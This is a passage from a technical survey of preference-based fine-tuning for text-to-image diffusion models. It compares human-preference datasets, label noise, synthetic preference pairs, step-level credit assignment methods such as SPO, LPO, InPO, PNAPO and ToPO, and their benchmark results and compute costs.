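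HPD v2's total of 798,090 comparisons overstates how many separate decisions people made. Of these comparisons, 645,090 come from 107,515 rankings in which one person ranked four images. Each ranking gives six pairs, but some follow from others, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v1 (2023) | 584,747 | about 38,000 | Web users, 4,375 of them in the training portion |
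| HPD v2 (2023) | 798,090 | about 108,000 | 57 paid contractors |
| ImageRewardDB (2023) | 136,892 | 8,878 | Annotators from a data-labelling company |
| HPDv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | over 100,000 | Screened annotators and Midjourney users |

By the time Kirstain and colleagues wrote their paper, the application had logged 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users, but their experiments used the smaller, filtered set in the table. ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind *ImageReward*, took two months to collect.

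Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, built HPDv3 by adding images from newer generators, 57,759 professional-quality photographs and 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users had already picked their favourites. Except for the Midjourney images, 9 to 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

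### Why a single choice teaches so little

A choice between two images carries at most one bit of information, so the 851,293 choices in Pick-a-Pic v2 come to at most about 106 kilobytes, far less than a typical phone photo. The images hold much more information, but the model can learn which ones people liked only from the choices.

The choices are also noisy. On average, two ImageRewardDB annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. If every pair of images divided people in the same proportion, a single vote would go against the majority about 22% of the time and provide only about 0.24 bits of information about what the majority prefers.

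People agree much more on some real pairs than on others. Wu and colleagues found 93.1% agreement when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Labels are therefore least reliable when the two images are of similar quality, and these are the comparisons a developer needs to improve an already good model.

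Asking more people about each pair reduces errors from careless clicks. If each vote is right 78% of the time, the majority of three votes is right about 88% of the time. But extra votes can't settle a real difference in taste. When Ma and colleagues trained a scoring model on HPDv3, they kept only the annotated pairs with more than 95% confidence between annotators. This gives cleaner labels but removes the pairs people disagree about.

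A general model also has to handle many kinds of prompt. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on tuning fast generators, reports that Pick-a-Pic v2 covers 58,960 prompts, which gives an average of about 14 pairs per prompt. The pairs are spread very unevenly across prompts. Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times made up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts in the original Pick-a-Pic but supplied 34.9% of the examples, so anyone who kept clicking on one prompt gained extra influence. Kirstain and colleagues corrected for this in their scoring model by giving frequent prompts less weight, but the basic Diffusion-DPO loss makes no such correction.

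Finally, "better" doesn't correspond to a single visual feature that a network can learn. Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* that winning and losing images in Pick-a-Pic v2 overlap heavily in CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. A narrower aim needs far fewer labels. Yang and colleagues improved the hands in one model's pictures with 1,000 labelled images per round, and censored sampling can work with a few minutes of labelling.

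### How many comparisons the results require

These are good reasons to expect more comparisons to help, but they don't show that anyone needs 851,293. Part of the reason for training on that many is that Pick-a-Pic v2 contains them.

The clearest test of dataset size involves a scoring model rather than an image generator. *ImageReward* trained its scoring model on rankings for 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 prompts, and its accuracy at predicting people's choices was 63.1%, 63.2%, 64.7% and 65.1% respectively. Eight times as much data added two percentage points, which is not surprising when annotators agree with each other only 65.3% of the time.

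For image generators, several results suggest that choosing pairs well matters more than having many. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), human judges preferred SDXL trained on a filtered part of Pick-a-Pic v2 to SDXL trained on all of it. However, the filter used PickScore, which was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic. Filtering also reduces the computation needed for training, but not the work of collecting the full dataset.

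Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, compared three datasets of human preferences, using the same training methods on each. The smallest, which they call OpenPref, has 7,459 pairs of images from newer models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The table gives win rates over the original model on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over five automatic measures. DSPO is another preference loss.

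| Training data | Comparisons | SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SD 1.5, DSPO | SDXL, DSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 | 798,090 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 50.2 |
| OpenPref | 7,459 | 50.1 | 47.3 | 65.6 | 50.0 |

Diffusion-DPO improves by two to five points with about a hundred times as much data. DSPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 does best with the smallest dataset. But these training runs seem to have benefited little from the large datasets. The Diffusion-DPO models that Wallace and colleagues released, also trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored 56.9% and 59.4% in the same test, well above the 52.0% and 52.4% in the table.

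Bansal and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Singh, Khanna and Moturi, who got better results from a carefully selected 5% of the preference data than from all of it. The comparisons above vary the number of pairs, but they also change which pairs the model sees or which generators made the images. Training the same model on random subsets of different sizes from one dataset would isolate the effect of size. The existing comparisons are good evidence that the public datasets contain many unhelpful pairs, but weaker evidence about how small a good dataset could be.

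### Old images and a self-selected crowd

The images in Pick-a-Pic came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The newest Stable Diffusion version represented in HPD v2 is 2.0. Researchers still train on these images. For example, *Towards General Preference Alignment*, from May 2026, uses the first version of Pick-a-Pic.

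The winner of a comparison can be a poor picture. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winners from Pick-a-Pic v2 with implausible details and unnatural colours. A weak model can still learn from such images, but a stronger one may pick up their faults.

Their measurements fit this explanation. When they applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Pick-a-Pic v2, its human preference scores rose, but its score on DeQA, a network that rates perceptual image quality, fell from 4.09 to 3.96. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the DeQA score rose from 3.70 to 3.78. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic likewise helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not SDXL.

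The contributors to Pick-a-Pic are also unusual, because they had all seen a post about it on social media and enjoyed making AI images enough to keep clicking. Kirstain and colleagues found that these users generally preferred SDXL images with a classifier-free guidance scale of 9 to images with a scale of 3, although high guidance gives a worse FID. Many pairs in the dataset differ in guidance scale, so a model trained on Pick-a-Pic may partly be learning the look of stronger guidance.

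Some newer work treats disagreement between raters as information. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user identifiers to learn separate preferences for the 631 users with the most pairs. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces a dataset of 70,000 individual ratings of 5,000 images, about 14 per image. The images come from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Such a dataset can show that two people want different things, unlike one that records only a single winner per pair.

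### Likes and dislikes for single images

Diffusion-KTO, the method from *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, needs no pairs. A person gives each image a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Let $s = \beta T w_t (e_{\text{ref}} - e_\theta)$ measure how much better the trained model is than the reference model at denoising the image. The loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = -\text{sigmoid}\big(y\,(s - Q)\big)$$

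where $y$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The baseline $Q$ estimates how far the trained model has moved from the reference model overall. Training raises $s$ above the baseline for liked images and lowers it below the baseline for disliked ones.

The sigmoid here has no logarithm in front of it, so it flattens in both directions. An image has the most influence when $s$ is close to $Q$, and little when $s$ is far from $Q$, whether the model fits the image's label or contradicts it. Diffusion-KTO should therefore be less affected by mistaken clicks than DPO, which gives the most weight to the labels that are least likely under the model.

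Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, tested the released Diffusion-KTO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Parti-Prompts, 1,632 prompts of varied subject and difficulty. Its average ImageReward score was 0.59, compared with 0.35 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.17 for the original model. But the likes and dislikes used to train it also came from Pick-a-Pic, so the result shows that labels on single images can replace pairs, not that a small number of labels is enough.

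Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect from an ordinary app, but they carry biases that pairs avoid. An image may get a thumbs down because its prompt was difficult, whereas both images in a pair share a prompt. A strict user will also dislike images that a generous one would like.

### Rankings from scoring models

RankDPO, which Karthik, Coskun and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces human votes with scoring models. These models rank several images generated for each prompt, and the training loss uses the whole ranking.

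Wang, Ermon and colleagues go a step further with a method called LAIR, which also uses the sizes of the scores. They grouped the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 by prompt and scored every image with PickScore. For a group of $N$ images, a softmax turns the scores into shares $p_i$ that add up to one, with higher shares for better images. Each image's weight is its share minus the average share, $a_i = p_i - 1/N$, and the loss for the group is

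$$L_{\text{LAIR}} = -\sum_i a_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is again the trained model's improvement over the reference model, but without beta. The first term favours images with positive weights, and the second penalises any large change. The loss is lowest when $s_i = N a_i / 2\lambda$, so every image has a finite target, much as each pair does in IPO.

Suppose four images have shares of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Their weights are 0.30, 0, −0.10 and −0.20. The second image's share is average for its group, so LAIR pushes it neither up nor down. DPO would treat it as the loser in a pair with the best image and push it down.

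LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward score on Parti-Prompts to 0.81. Its advantage over Diffusion-DPO was much smaller on SDXL, where LAIR scored 1.10 and Diffusion-DPO scored 1.07. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, LAIR raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 42.4% to 51.4%, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 43.3%.

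Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the score information to see what mattered, again using ImageReward scores on Parti-Prompts:

| Information used in training | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| RankDPO, their own implementation | 0.40 |
| LAIR with the order of the images only | 0.58 |
| LAIR with the best image only | 0.78 |
| LAIR with full scores | 0.81 |

Most of the gain comes from knowing which image is best. The result for RankDPO, a competing method, is weaker evidence because no official code was available and Wang and colleagues had to write their own version.

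LAIR needs no new votes, but it uses just as many images. Pick-a-Pic users' preferences still shape the training through the scoring model PickScore, which adds its own mistakes. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scores the prettier image above the one that follows the prompt. Careless human clicks partly cancel out over many pairs, but a scoring model can make the same mistake every time.

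### Worse prompts and damaged copies

When nobody is available to compare images, a program can create a preference pair by deliberately making one image worse. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) does this by damaging the prompt. Its method, DDSPO, starts with 200,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and randomly deletes 40% to 70% of the tokens in each. The frozen reference model makes the winner from the full prompt $c$ and the loser from the damaged prompt $c^-$.

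DDSPO also changes what the network has to predict. In place of the noise that the training program added, it uses the reference model's own predictions as targets. The bracket inside the log-sigmoid becomes

$$\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t, c)\|^2 - \Big(\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x^l_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c^-) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t, c)\|^2\Big)$$

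The first term keeps the trained model close to the reference model when the prompt is intact. The rest pushes the trained model's prediction for the intact prompt away from the reference model's prediction for the damaged one. Classifier-free guidance does something similar during generation, using an empty prompt instead of a damaged one, so DDSPO probably builds some of the effect of guidance into the weights.

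On GenEval, DDSPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 42.5% to 50.5% and SDXL from 52.3% to 60.5%. Diffusion-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 48.4% with the same artificial pairs, so the pairs account for most of the improvement. FID on COCO worsened from 13.1 to 16.4 with DDSPO and to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO.

To improve the look of the pictures, Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to produce uglier results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this version of DDSPO had a PickScore of 21.35, compared with 21.34 for Diffusion-DPO trained on human choices.

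DDSPO replaces the human label with the assumption that a fuller prompt makes a better picture. This is reasonable for prompt-following, but Wu and colleagues found that many DiffusionDB prompts contain contradictory style words, and that deleting some of them could improve the image. The reference model also supplies every target, so DDSPO can make the trained model use its existing abilities more reliably but can't provide a better picture to learn from than the reference model makes.

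Bansal and colleagues' method, PrefLens, damages the image instead of the prompt. It starts with the 7,459 human preference pairs in OpenPref and makes 100 damaged copies of each winning image by applying 3 to 11 random changes, such as blur, noise, colour shifts and warping. Two scoring models then help select a varied set of copies that clearly differ from the original, and these serve as the losers.

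With Diffusion-DPO, PrefLens raised the average win rate over the original model from 50.1% to 69.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 47.3% to 73.7% on SDXL. Three people also ranked pictures from the original SDXL, the version trained on OpenPref and the PrefLens version. For Pick-a-Pic prompts, they put the PrefLens picture first 60.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on OpenPref's winners alone didn't help, so the damaged copies must have helped.

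PrefLens needs fewer human labels but not fewer training pairs, since it can draw on nearly 746,000 damaged copies. The type of damage also matters a great deal. When SDXL was trained with copies from AugMix, an existing recipe for altering images, it won only 20.0% of comparisons with the original SDXL. Bansal and colleagues think many of those copies looked too much like the preferred images. Because the programmer chooses the types of damage, the model learns to avoid blur and warping but learns little about faults that aren't on the list, such as a dull composition.

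### Preferences between captions

Another group of methods compares texts. Text Preference Optimization, the method in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025), takes one image with its prompt and uses a language model to alter the prompt so that it no longer fits the image. It then trains the diffusion model to favour the matching prompt over the altered one for that image.

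This method needs no comparisons between images, but it does need many images. The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on more than 780,000 captioned AI-generated pictures, and the second uses 100,000 of them. The comparison teaches the model only to match the text, so any improvement in aesthetic quality has to come from the pictures, which people had already selected for how good they were.

Normally the winning and losing images share a prompt, even though it may describe the loser badly. Saeidi and colleagues' method, DCPO, keeps the human choice but gives each image its own caption. In the best version, a vision model describes both images, and a paraphrasing model then distorts the loser's description. They used 20,000 examples from Pick-a-Pic v2.

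On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the GenEval score rose from 47.8% to 51.0%, compared with 48.6% for Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. Most of the improvement was in counting, where accuracy rose from 35% to 54%, while accuracy on object positions fell from 9% to 5%. The PickScore changed little, from 20.30 to 20.57. Saeidi and colleagues needed far fewer human choices for a modest gain, but their training also depends on the captioning model's descriptions, including its mistakes.

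### Photographs as winners

Chen, Deng and colleagues use professional photographs from HPDv3 as winners, rather than generated images, and keep only the more colourful ones. A program finds the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an old Stable Diffusion model repaints that part, usually badly. The repainted copy is the loser.

Training has two stages. The first contrasts photographs with the model's fresh pictures, to make its output more like photographs in general. The second applies Diffusion-DPO to the photographs and their repainted copies. The table compares the results with those of Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. HPSv3 is the scoring model that Ma and colleagues trained on HPDv3.

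| Model and training data | Pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, original | none | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,000 | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| SD 1.5, photographs | 512 | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, original | none | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,000 | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
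| SD 3.5 Medium, photographs | 512 | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

With 512 pairs, the photograph method matches or beats the full dataset on every measure in the table. In a separate test with 60 prompts, 18 people preferred its version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the alternatives.

Two of the measures are biased towards the method, however, because the 512 photographs were selected from a larger pool using PickScore, and HPSv3 was trained on preferences from the dataset that the photographs came from. ImageReward and the human test are better evidence, and their results agree with the other two.

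The figure of 512 also leaves out the pictures the model generates during the first stage, and that stage accounts for most of the improvement. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised the HPSv3 score from 5.98 to 6.83, while the second stage alone raised it only to 6.11.

Chen and colleagues found that increasing the number of pairs from 256 to 512 helped, but adding more brought diminishing returns. They had picked the highest-scoring photographs first, so larger sets probably had lower average quality. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effects of size and selection.

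Human judgement still shapes the data here too. Photographers chose what to shoot, an aesthetic scoring model selected the top 10% in each category, and the colour filter favoured vivid pictures. Photographs also can't show a dragon or a cartoon, and Kirstain and colleagues argue that image generators are mainly used to make things no camera could capture.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a site for sharing them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, these did better than the photographs on all six automatic measures, with an ImageReward score of 0.74 compared with 0.38. The winners evidently have to be good images but don't have to be real photographs. On Civitai, the people judging what was good were again enthusiasts for AI images.

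## Which denoising step a preference should correct

People judge a finished picture, but training changes the separate denoising steps that produce it. Diffusion-DPO applies the same label at every noise level. Early steps settle a picture's layout and late steps its detail, so the label can be wrong for the late steps if the preferred picture has a better layout but worse detail.

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred picture shows both animals in a sensible arrangement, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. The rejected picture has a worse layout and better details. At low noise levels, training on this pair favours the picture with worse details.

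Such conflicts seem to be common. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) compared winners and losers in Pick-a-Pic v1. Nearly half the winners had a lower aesthetic score than the loser, around 40% had a lower CLIP score, and over 70% did worse on at least one of the two. Both scores are rough, and two unrelated scores with these rates would also give about 70% (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7), but the winner of a comparison clearly isn't always better in every respect.

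Credit assignment means working out which steps made a result better or worse. Diffusion-DPO assumes that preferences are constant across steps, which Liu and colleagues call a key limitation. According to *DRM* (2026), reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because it usually gives every step the finished picture's reward.

### Branching from one noisy image

Liang and colleagues' remedy, step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), compares candidates that differ by a single denoising step. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it works as follows:

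1. Start from pure noise and run the ordinary sampler until the noise level falls to 750 on a scale of 1,000.
2. From the current noisy image $x_t$, draw four candidates for the next image, $x_{t-1}$. They differ because the sampler adds fresh noise.
3. Score the candidates with a step-aware preference model, a network that receives the prompt, the noisy image and the noise level.
4. Train on the best candidate as winner and the worst as loser.
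5. Pick one of the four at random and repeat from step 2.

SPO's loss is the same as D3PO's, except that the winner and loser come from the same noisy image $x_t$. Both candidates inherit its layout, so they differ mostly in detail. Sharing $x_t$ also closes the gap in D3PO's derivation, because the normalising constant for a step depends only on $x_t$ and the prompt, and therefore cancels. On SDXL, single steps gave candidates too similar to rank reliably, so Liang and colleagues ran each candidate through four steps before scoring it.

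Continuing from a random candidate gave a PickScore of 21.43, compared with 20.53 for the untuned model. Always continuing from the best candidate reduced the score to 17.87. Liang and colleagues think this biases training towards unusually good intermediate images and keeps the model from learning from more varied ones.

The step-aware model's training still relies on the assumption SPO was meant to avoid, that the better finished picture is also the better noisy one. Liang and colleagues made the model by fine-tuning PickScore on Pick-a-Pic pairs, adding the same noise to both pictures and keeping the human label unchanged. The harm is probably limited, because SPO uses the model only to compare candidates that already share a layout.

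| Version of SDXL | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.95 | 0.54 | 5.95 | 53.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.64 | 0.94 | 6.02 | 59.6 |
| SPO | 23.06 | 1.08 | 6.36 | 55.2 |

Ten people also compared 300 pairs of pictures. They found SPO's picture more attractive than Diffusion-DPO's in 58.3% of pairs and less attractive in 22.5%. They most often judged the two pictures equal at matching the prompt. SPO's lower GenEval score fits its design, since it doesn't train the noisiest steps, where the number and position of objects take shape.

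### Whether the noisiest steps are worth training

Liang and colleagues left those steps out because extending SPO to all noise levels lowered the PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.43 to 19.77.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model* reports the opposite result for its method, LPO, on the same base model. Training only on noise levels from 750 to 950 gave a PickScore of 21.54, nearly as good as the 21.69 from training on all levels. Training only on levels from 0 to 200 gave 20.46, slightly below the untuned model's 20.56.

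The scorers probably explain the disagreement. SPO's scorer estimates the clean image from each noisy one, then scores that estimate with a network originally built for clear pictures. At high noise the estimate is blurry. LPO's scorer is itself a diffusion model, so it was pre-trained on noisy images. SPO therefore seems to fail at high noise because its scorer is inaccurate there, which gives little reason to think that early steps don't matter. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also builds its scorer from a diffusion model, and makes the assumed uncertainty of each comparison depend on the noise level.

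LPO also discards conflicting labels before training its scorer. It keeps a pair only if the winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser on two measures and has an aesthetic score no more than 0.5 lower, which leaves 168,539 of 511,840 pairs. Removing this filter lowered the GenEval score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 48.4% to 45.7%. In the same paper's tests on SDXL, LPO scored 59.3%, compared with 57.8% for Diffusion-DPO and 50.5% for SPO. Step-level training can therefore improve prompt-following too, if the scorer can judge the early steps.

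### Rewards for single steps and the rising loser

TailorPO, from *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025), predicts the clean image from each noisy candidate and scores that prediction with an existing reward model, so it does not need to train a new scorer.

Wu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (2025) that such a score is a biased measure of a step. It estimates the final reward of the whole path so far, so a bad step on a good path can still score well. Their method, RDPO, scores each step by how much it changes the predicted reward.

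This objection is sound when the two steps lie on separate paths, as in D3PO. It is much weaker against SPO and TailorPO, whose candidates start from the same noisy image. Suppose that image has a predicted reward of 5.0 and its candidates have 5.3 and 5.1. Subtracting 5.0 from both leaves 0.3 and 0.1, so their ranking doesn't change. RDPO also draws its candidates from one noisy image, so on the natural reading its correction can't change any ranking. Yet Wu and colleagues report that it raised the average aesthetic score on prompts about animals from 6.96 to 7.28. Some other difference between the two programs probably produced that gain.

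RDPO's other correction has better support. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the logarithms of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, for the winner and the loser. The DPO loss depends only on $h_w - h_l$, so it can fall even when the loser becomes more likely, provided the winner gains more. When Wu and colleagues trained with D3PO, $h_l$ kept rising under each of three reward signals. They add a penalty for this:

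$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta(h_w - h_l) - \lambda \max(0, h_l)\big)$$

The penalty applies only when the loser is more likely than it was under the reference model. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would reward the rise, but its explanation makes the intention clear.)

The table gives aesthetic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the animal prompts, with the untuned model at 5.79.

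| Method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 6.46 | 7.33 |
| SPO | 5.89 | 6.54 |
| TailorPO | 6.66 | 7.51 |
| RDPO | 7.28 | 7.80 |

Models trained on animals were then tested on Pick-a-Pic prompts. D3PO scored 5.20 and SPO 5.17, both below the untuned model's 5.28, while RDPO scored 5.77. These scores warrant some caution because the same aesthetic scorer provided both the training signal and the evaluation.

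A rising $h_l$ is also less alarming than it sounds, because some rise is expected whenever the model changes. The losers in these methods are usually the trained model's own samples, and the average of this log-ratio over a model's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference model, which can't be negative. Wu and colleagues worry that disliked samples may include violent or distorted pictures, but their penalty can at best stop the loser from becoming more likely than it was in the original model, so it can't replace a ban.

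### Finding the noise behind a picture

Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to finished pictures, which causes another problem with assigning credit. Starting from that noise, the model would generally have made a different picture, so the label is applied to steps that the model would not have taken to reach the picture people judged.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, look for noise that does lead to the picture. They use DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding fresh noise, so that each starting noise leads to one picture. Running it backwards from a finished picture, a process called inversion, gives an estimate of the noisy image $x_t$ that the model would have passed through. The noise in that image is

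$$\tau = \frac{x_t - \alpha_t x_0}{\sigma_t}$$

InPO then uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with this $x_t$ in place of the randomly noised picture and $\tau$ in place of the random noise $\epsilon$. The inversion normally takes ten steps and ignores the prompt, because inverting with classifier-free guidance made the results worse. Inversion gives only an estimate, and it can't recover the original noise for most of the pictures in Pick-a-Pic, because other models made them.

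Lu and colleagues trained for only 400 updates of 1,024 pairs each. On the HPD v2 prompts, InPO's version of SDXL scored higher than Diffusion-DPO's under the HPS reward model 65.8% of the time. But it had the higher CLIP score only 46.9% of the time on those prompts and 42.3% on Parti-Prompts, so it may follow prompts less closely.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, InPO beat Diffusion-DPO 84.1% of the time by HPS, but it had the advantage of starting from a model already fine-tuned on winning pictures. Against a model fine-tuned this way, its win rate was 58.9%. Without that advantage, InPO still reached a median PickScore of 21.76, compared with 21.27 for Diffusion-DPO, so inversion seems to help by itself. Making the inversion more precise by going from 3 steps to 30 raised the PickScore only from 21.83 to 21.96, while training time rose from 36 to 136 GPU hours.

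### Storing the noise instead

Inversion would be unnecessary if somebody had kept the noise. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, propose doing so for rectified-flow models, a kind of flow-matching model whose paths from noise to image are nearly straight. Their method, PNAPO, has the model make two pictures for each of 20,000 prompts and saves the starting noise $x_T$ with each picture. With time running from 0 at the picture to 1 at the noise, a point on the path is then approximately

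$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T$$

Training compares the trained and reference models' velocity errors at that point. The comparison takes one line of arithmetic, as in Diffusion-DPO, but it uses the noise paired with the picture rather than noise drawn at random.

PNAPO also varies beta, using a larger value for pairs with a larger reward gap and gradually halving it later in training. The table shows the two changes separately on FLUX.1-dev, a large rectified-flow model.

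| Training method | PickScore | HPS v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 |
| With stored noise | 23.06 | 31.08 |
| With varying beta | 23.00 | 30.96 |
| With both (PNAPO) | 23.19 | 31.71 |

Stored noise alone gives about 40% of the improvement in PickScore and under 30% of that in HPS v2.1. Together, the two changes improve the scores by more than the sum of their separate effects. HPS v2.1 scores also determined the winners in the training data, so PickScore is the fairer measure. On GenEval, PNAPO raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.65 to 0.69, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.66. In a small test, ten people judged 20 pairs each and slightly preferred PNAPO's pictures overall, choosing them in 56% of cases.

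### Credit by place, time and word

*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) divides credit within the picture as well as between steps. Its example is a robot with the number 42 on its chest. One picture may be preferred because the number is legible, but Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit over the whole picture, including a background that the prompt doesn't mention.

ToPO works out the weights from the frozen reference model. It adds the same noise to the winner and the loser, at four noise levels, and compares the reference model's denoising errors at each location $s$:

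$$D(s) = |e^w_{\text{ref}}(s) - e^l_{\text{ref}}(s)|$$

ToPO gives more weight to locations and noise levels with larger gaps. It then uses cross-attention, the part of the network that links words to regions of the image, to find the prompt words that correspond to regions with large gaps. It gives further weight to the regions linked to those words. The weights set how strongly the loss applies at each location and noise level, but the human label still determines which picture to favour.

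The gap is an indirect clue to why a rater preferred one picture. If one picture has a crowd where the other has a clear sky, the gap there is large even if the rater cared only about a face elsewhere. In a test with 300 controlled cases, words for colours, shapes and textures received 26% to 40% more weight than other words when they were the point of difference. Words for numbers and spatial relations did not receive clearly more weight.

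In a blind test on SDXL, 16 people preferred ToPO's picture overall to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% of comparisons, and preferred it for faithfulness to the prompt in 65.3%. Over three matched training runs on SDXL, the average ImageReward score was 1.03 with ToPO and 0.93 with Diffusion-DPO, while PickScore and the aesthetic score were very slightly lower with ToPO.

The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 look more dramatic but are harder to interpret.

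| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on winners (ToPO's starting point) | 21.18 | 0.64 | 48.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO, released version | 20.95 | 0.25 | 45.9 |
| ToPO with equal weights everywhere | 21.24 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| ToPO with its weights shuffled | 21.38 | 0.74 | 49.3 |
| ToPO | 21.54 | 0.81 | 50.9 |

With equal weights, ToPO keeps over 90% of its ImageReward advantage over Diffusion-DPO, so most of that advantage does not come from finer credit assignment. The weights matter more for PickScore and GenEval, but even on these metrics shuffled weights did better than equal ones. That is unexpected if the weights help because they are placed correctly, though each ablation is a single run.

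Another doubt is that the matched Diffusion-DPO runs are a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues say these runs started from the same fine-tuned model as ToPO, yet they ended with an average ImageReward score of 0.25, far below that model's 0.64. Either the training damaged the model or the setup differed from the description.

### The price of finer credit

Each update takes more compute with these methods. SPO generates and scores four candidates at a time, InPO runs the model backwards for every picture, and ToPO needs eight extra passes through the reference model for each pair. Their reported total compute is still much lower than Diffusion-DPO's, mainly because training needs fewer updates.

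| Method and base model | GPU hours | Diffusion-DPO, same paper |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, SD 1.5 | 80 | 384 |
| SPO, SDXL | 234 | 4,800 |
| LPO, SD 1.5 | 23 | 240 |
| LPO, SDXL | 92 | 2,560 |
| InPO, SD 1.5 | 57.6 | 204.8 |
| PNAPO, SD 3 Medium | 20.8 | 249.6 |
| PNAPO, FLUX.1-dev | 35.2 | 422.4 |

The SPO and LPO totals are for A100 processors and include training the scorer. The others are for the newer H800, and PNAPO's include training but apparently not generating its 40,000 pictures. The papers give different times for Diffusion-DPO, but even by the lower estimate, SPO takes a third as long on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Finer credit is not the only way to save time, since APO roughly halved the training time without deciding which steps deserve credit.

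The best evidence that step-level credit improves the pictures is Liang and colleagues' comparison of SPO with D3PO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both methods used the same 4,000 prompts and a scorer derived from PickScore, but D3PO applied the preference between finished pictures to every step. SPO scored higher on PickScore (21.43 against 20.76) and on aesthetics (5.89 against 5.53). Most other comparisons combine finer credit with a filter, a better starting model or a varying beta, so they don't isolate its effect.

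For older models, step-level credit seems worthwhile when looks matter most, although SPO and LPO bring back the separate scorer that DPO had removed. SPO also needs random denoising steps, which standard samplers for flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX don't have. For those models, keeping the noise is the easiest option because a program can usually recreate it from a saved random seed, though most public preference datasets kept only the pictures.

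## Reward models and training on fresh samples

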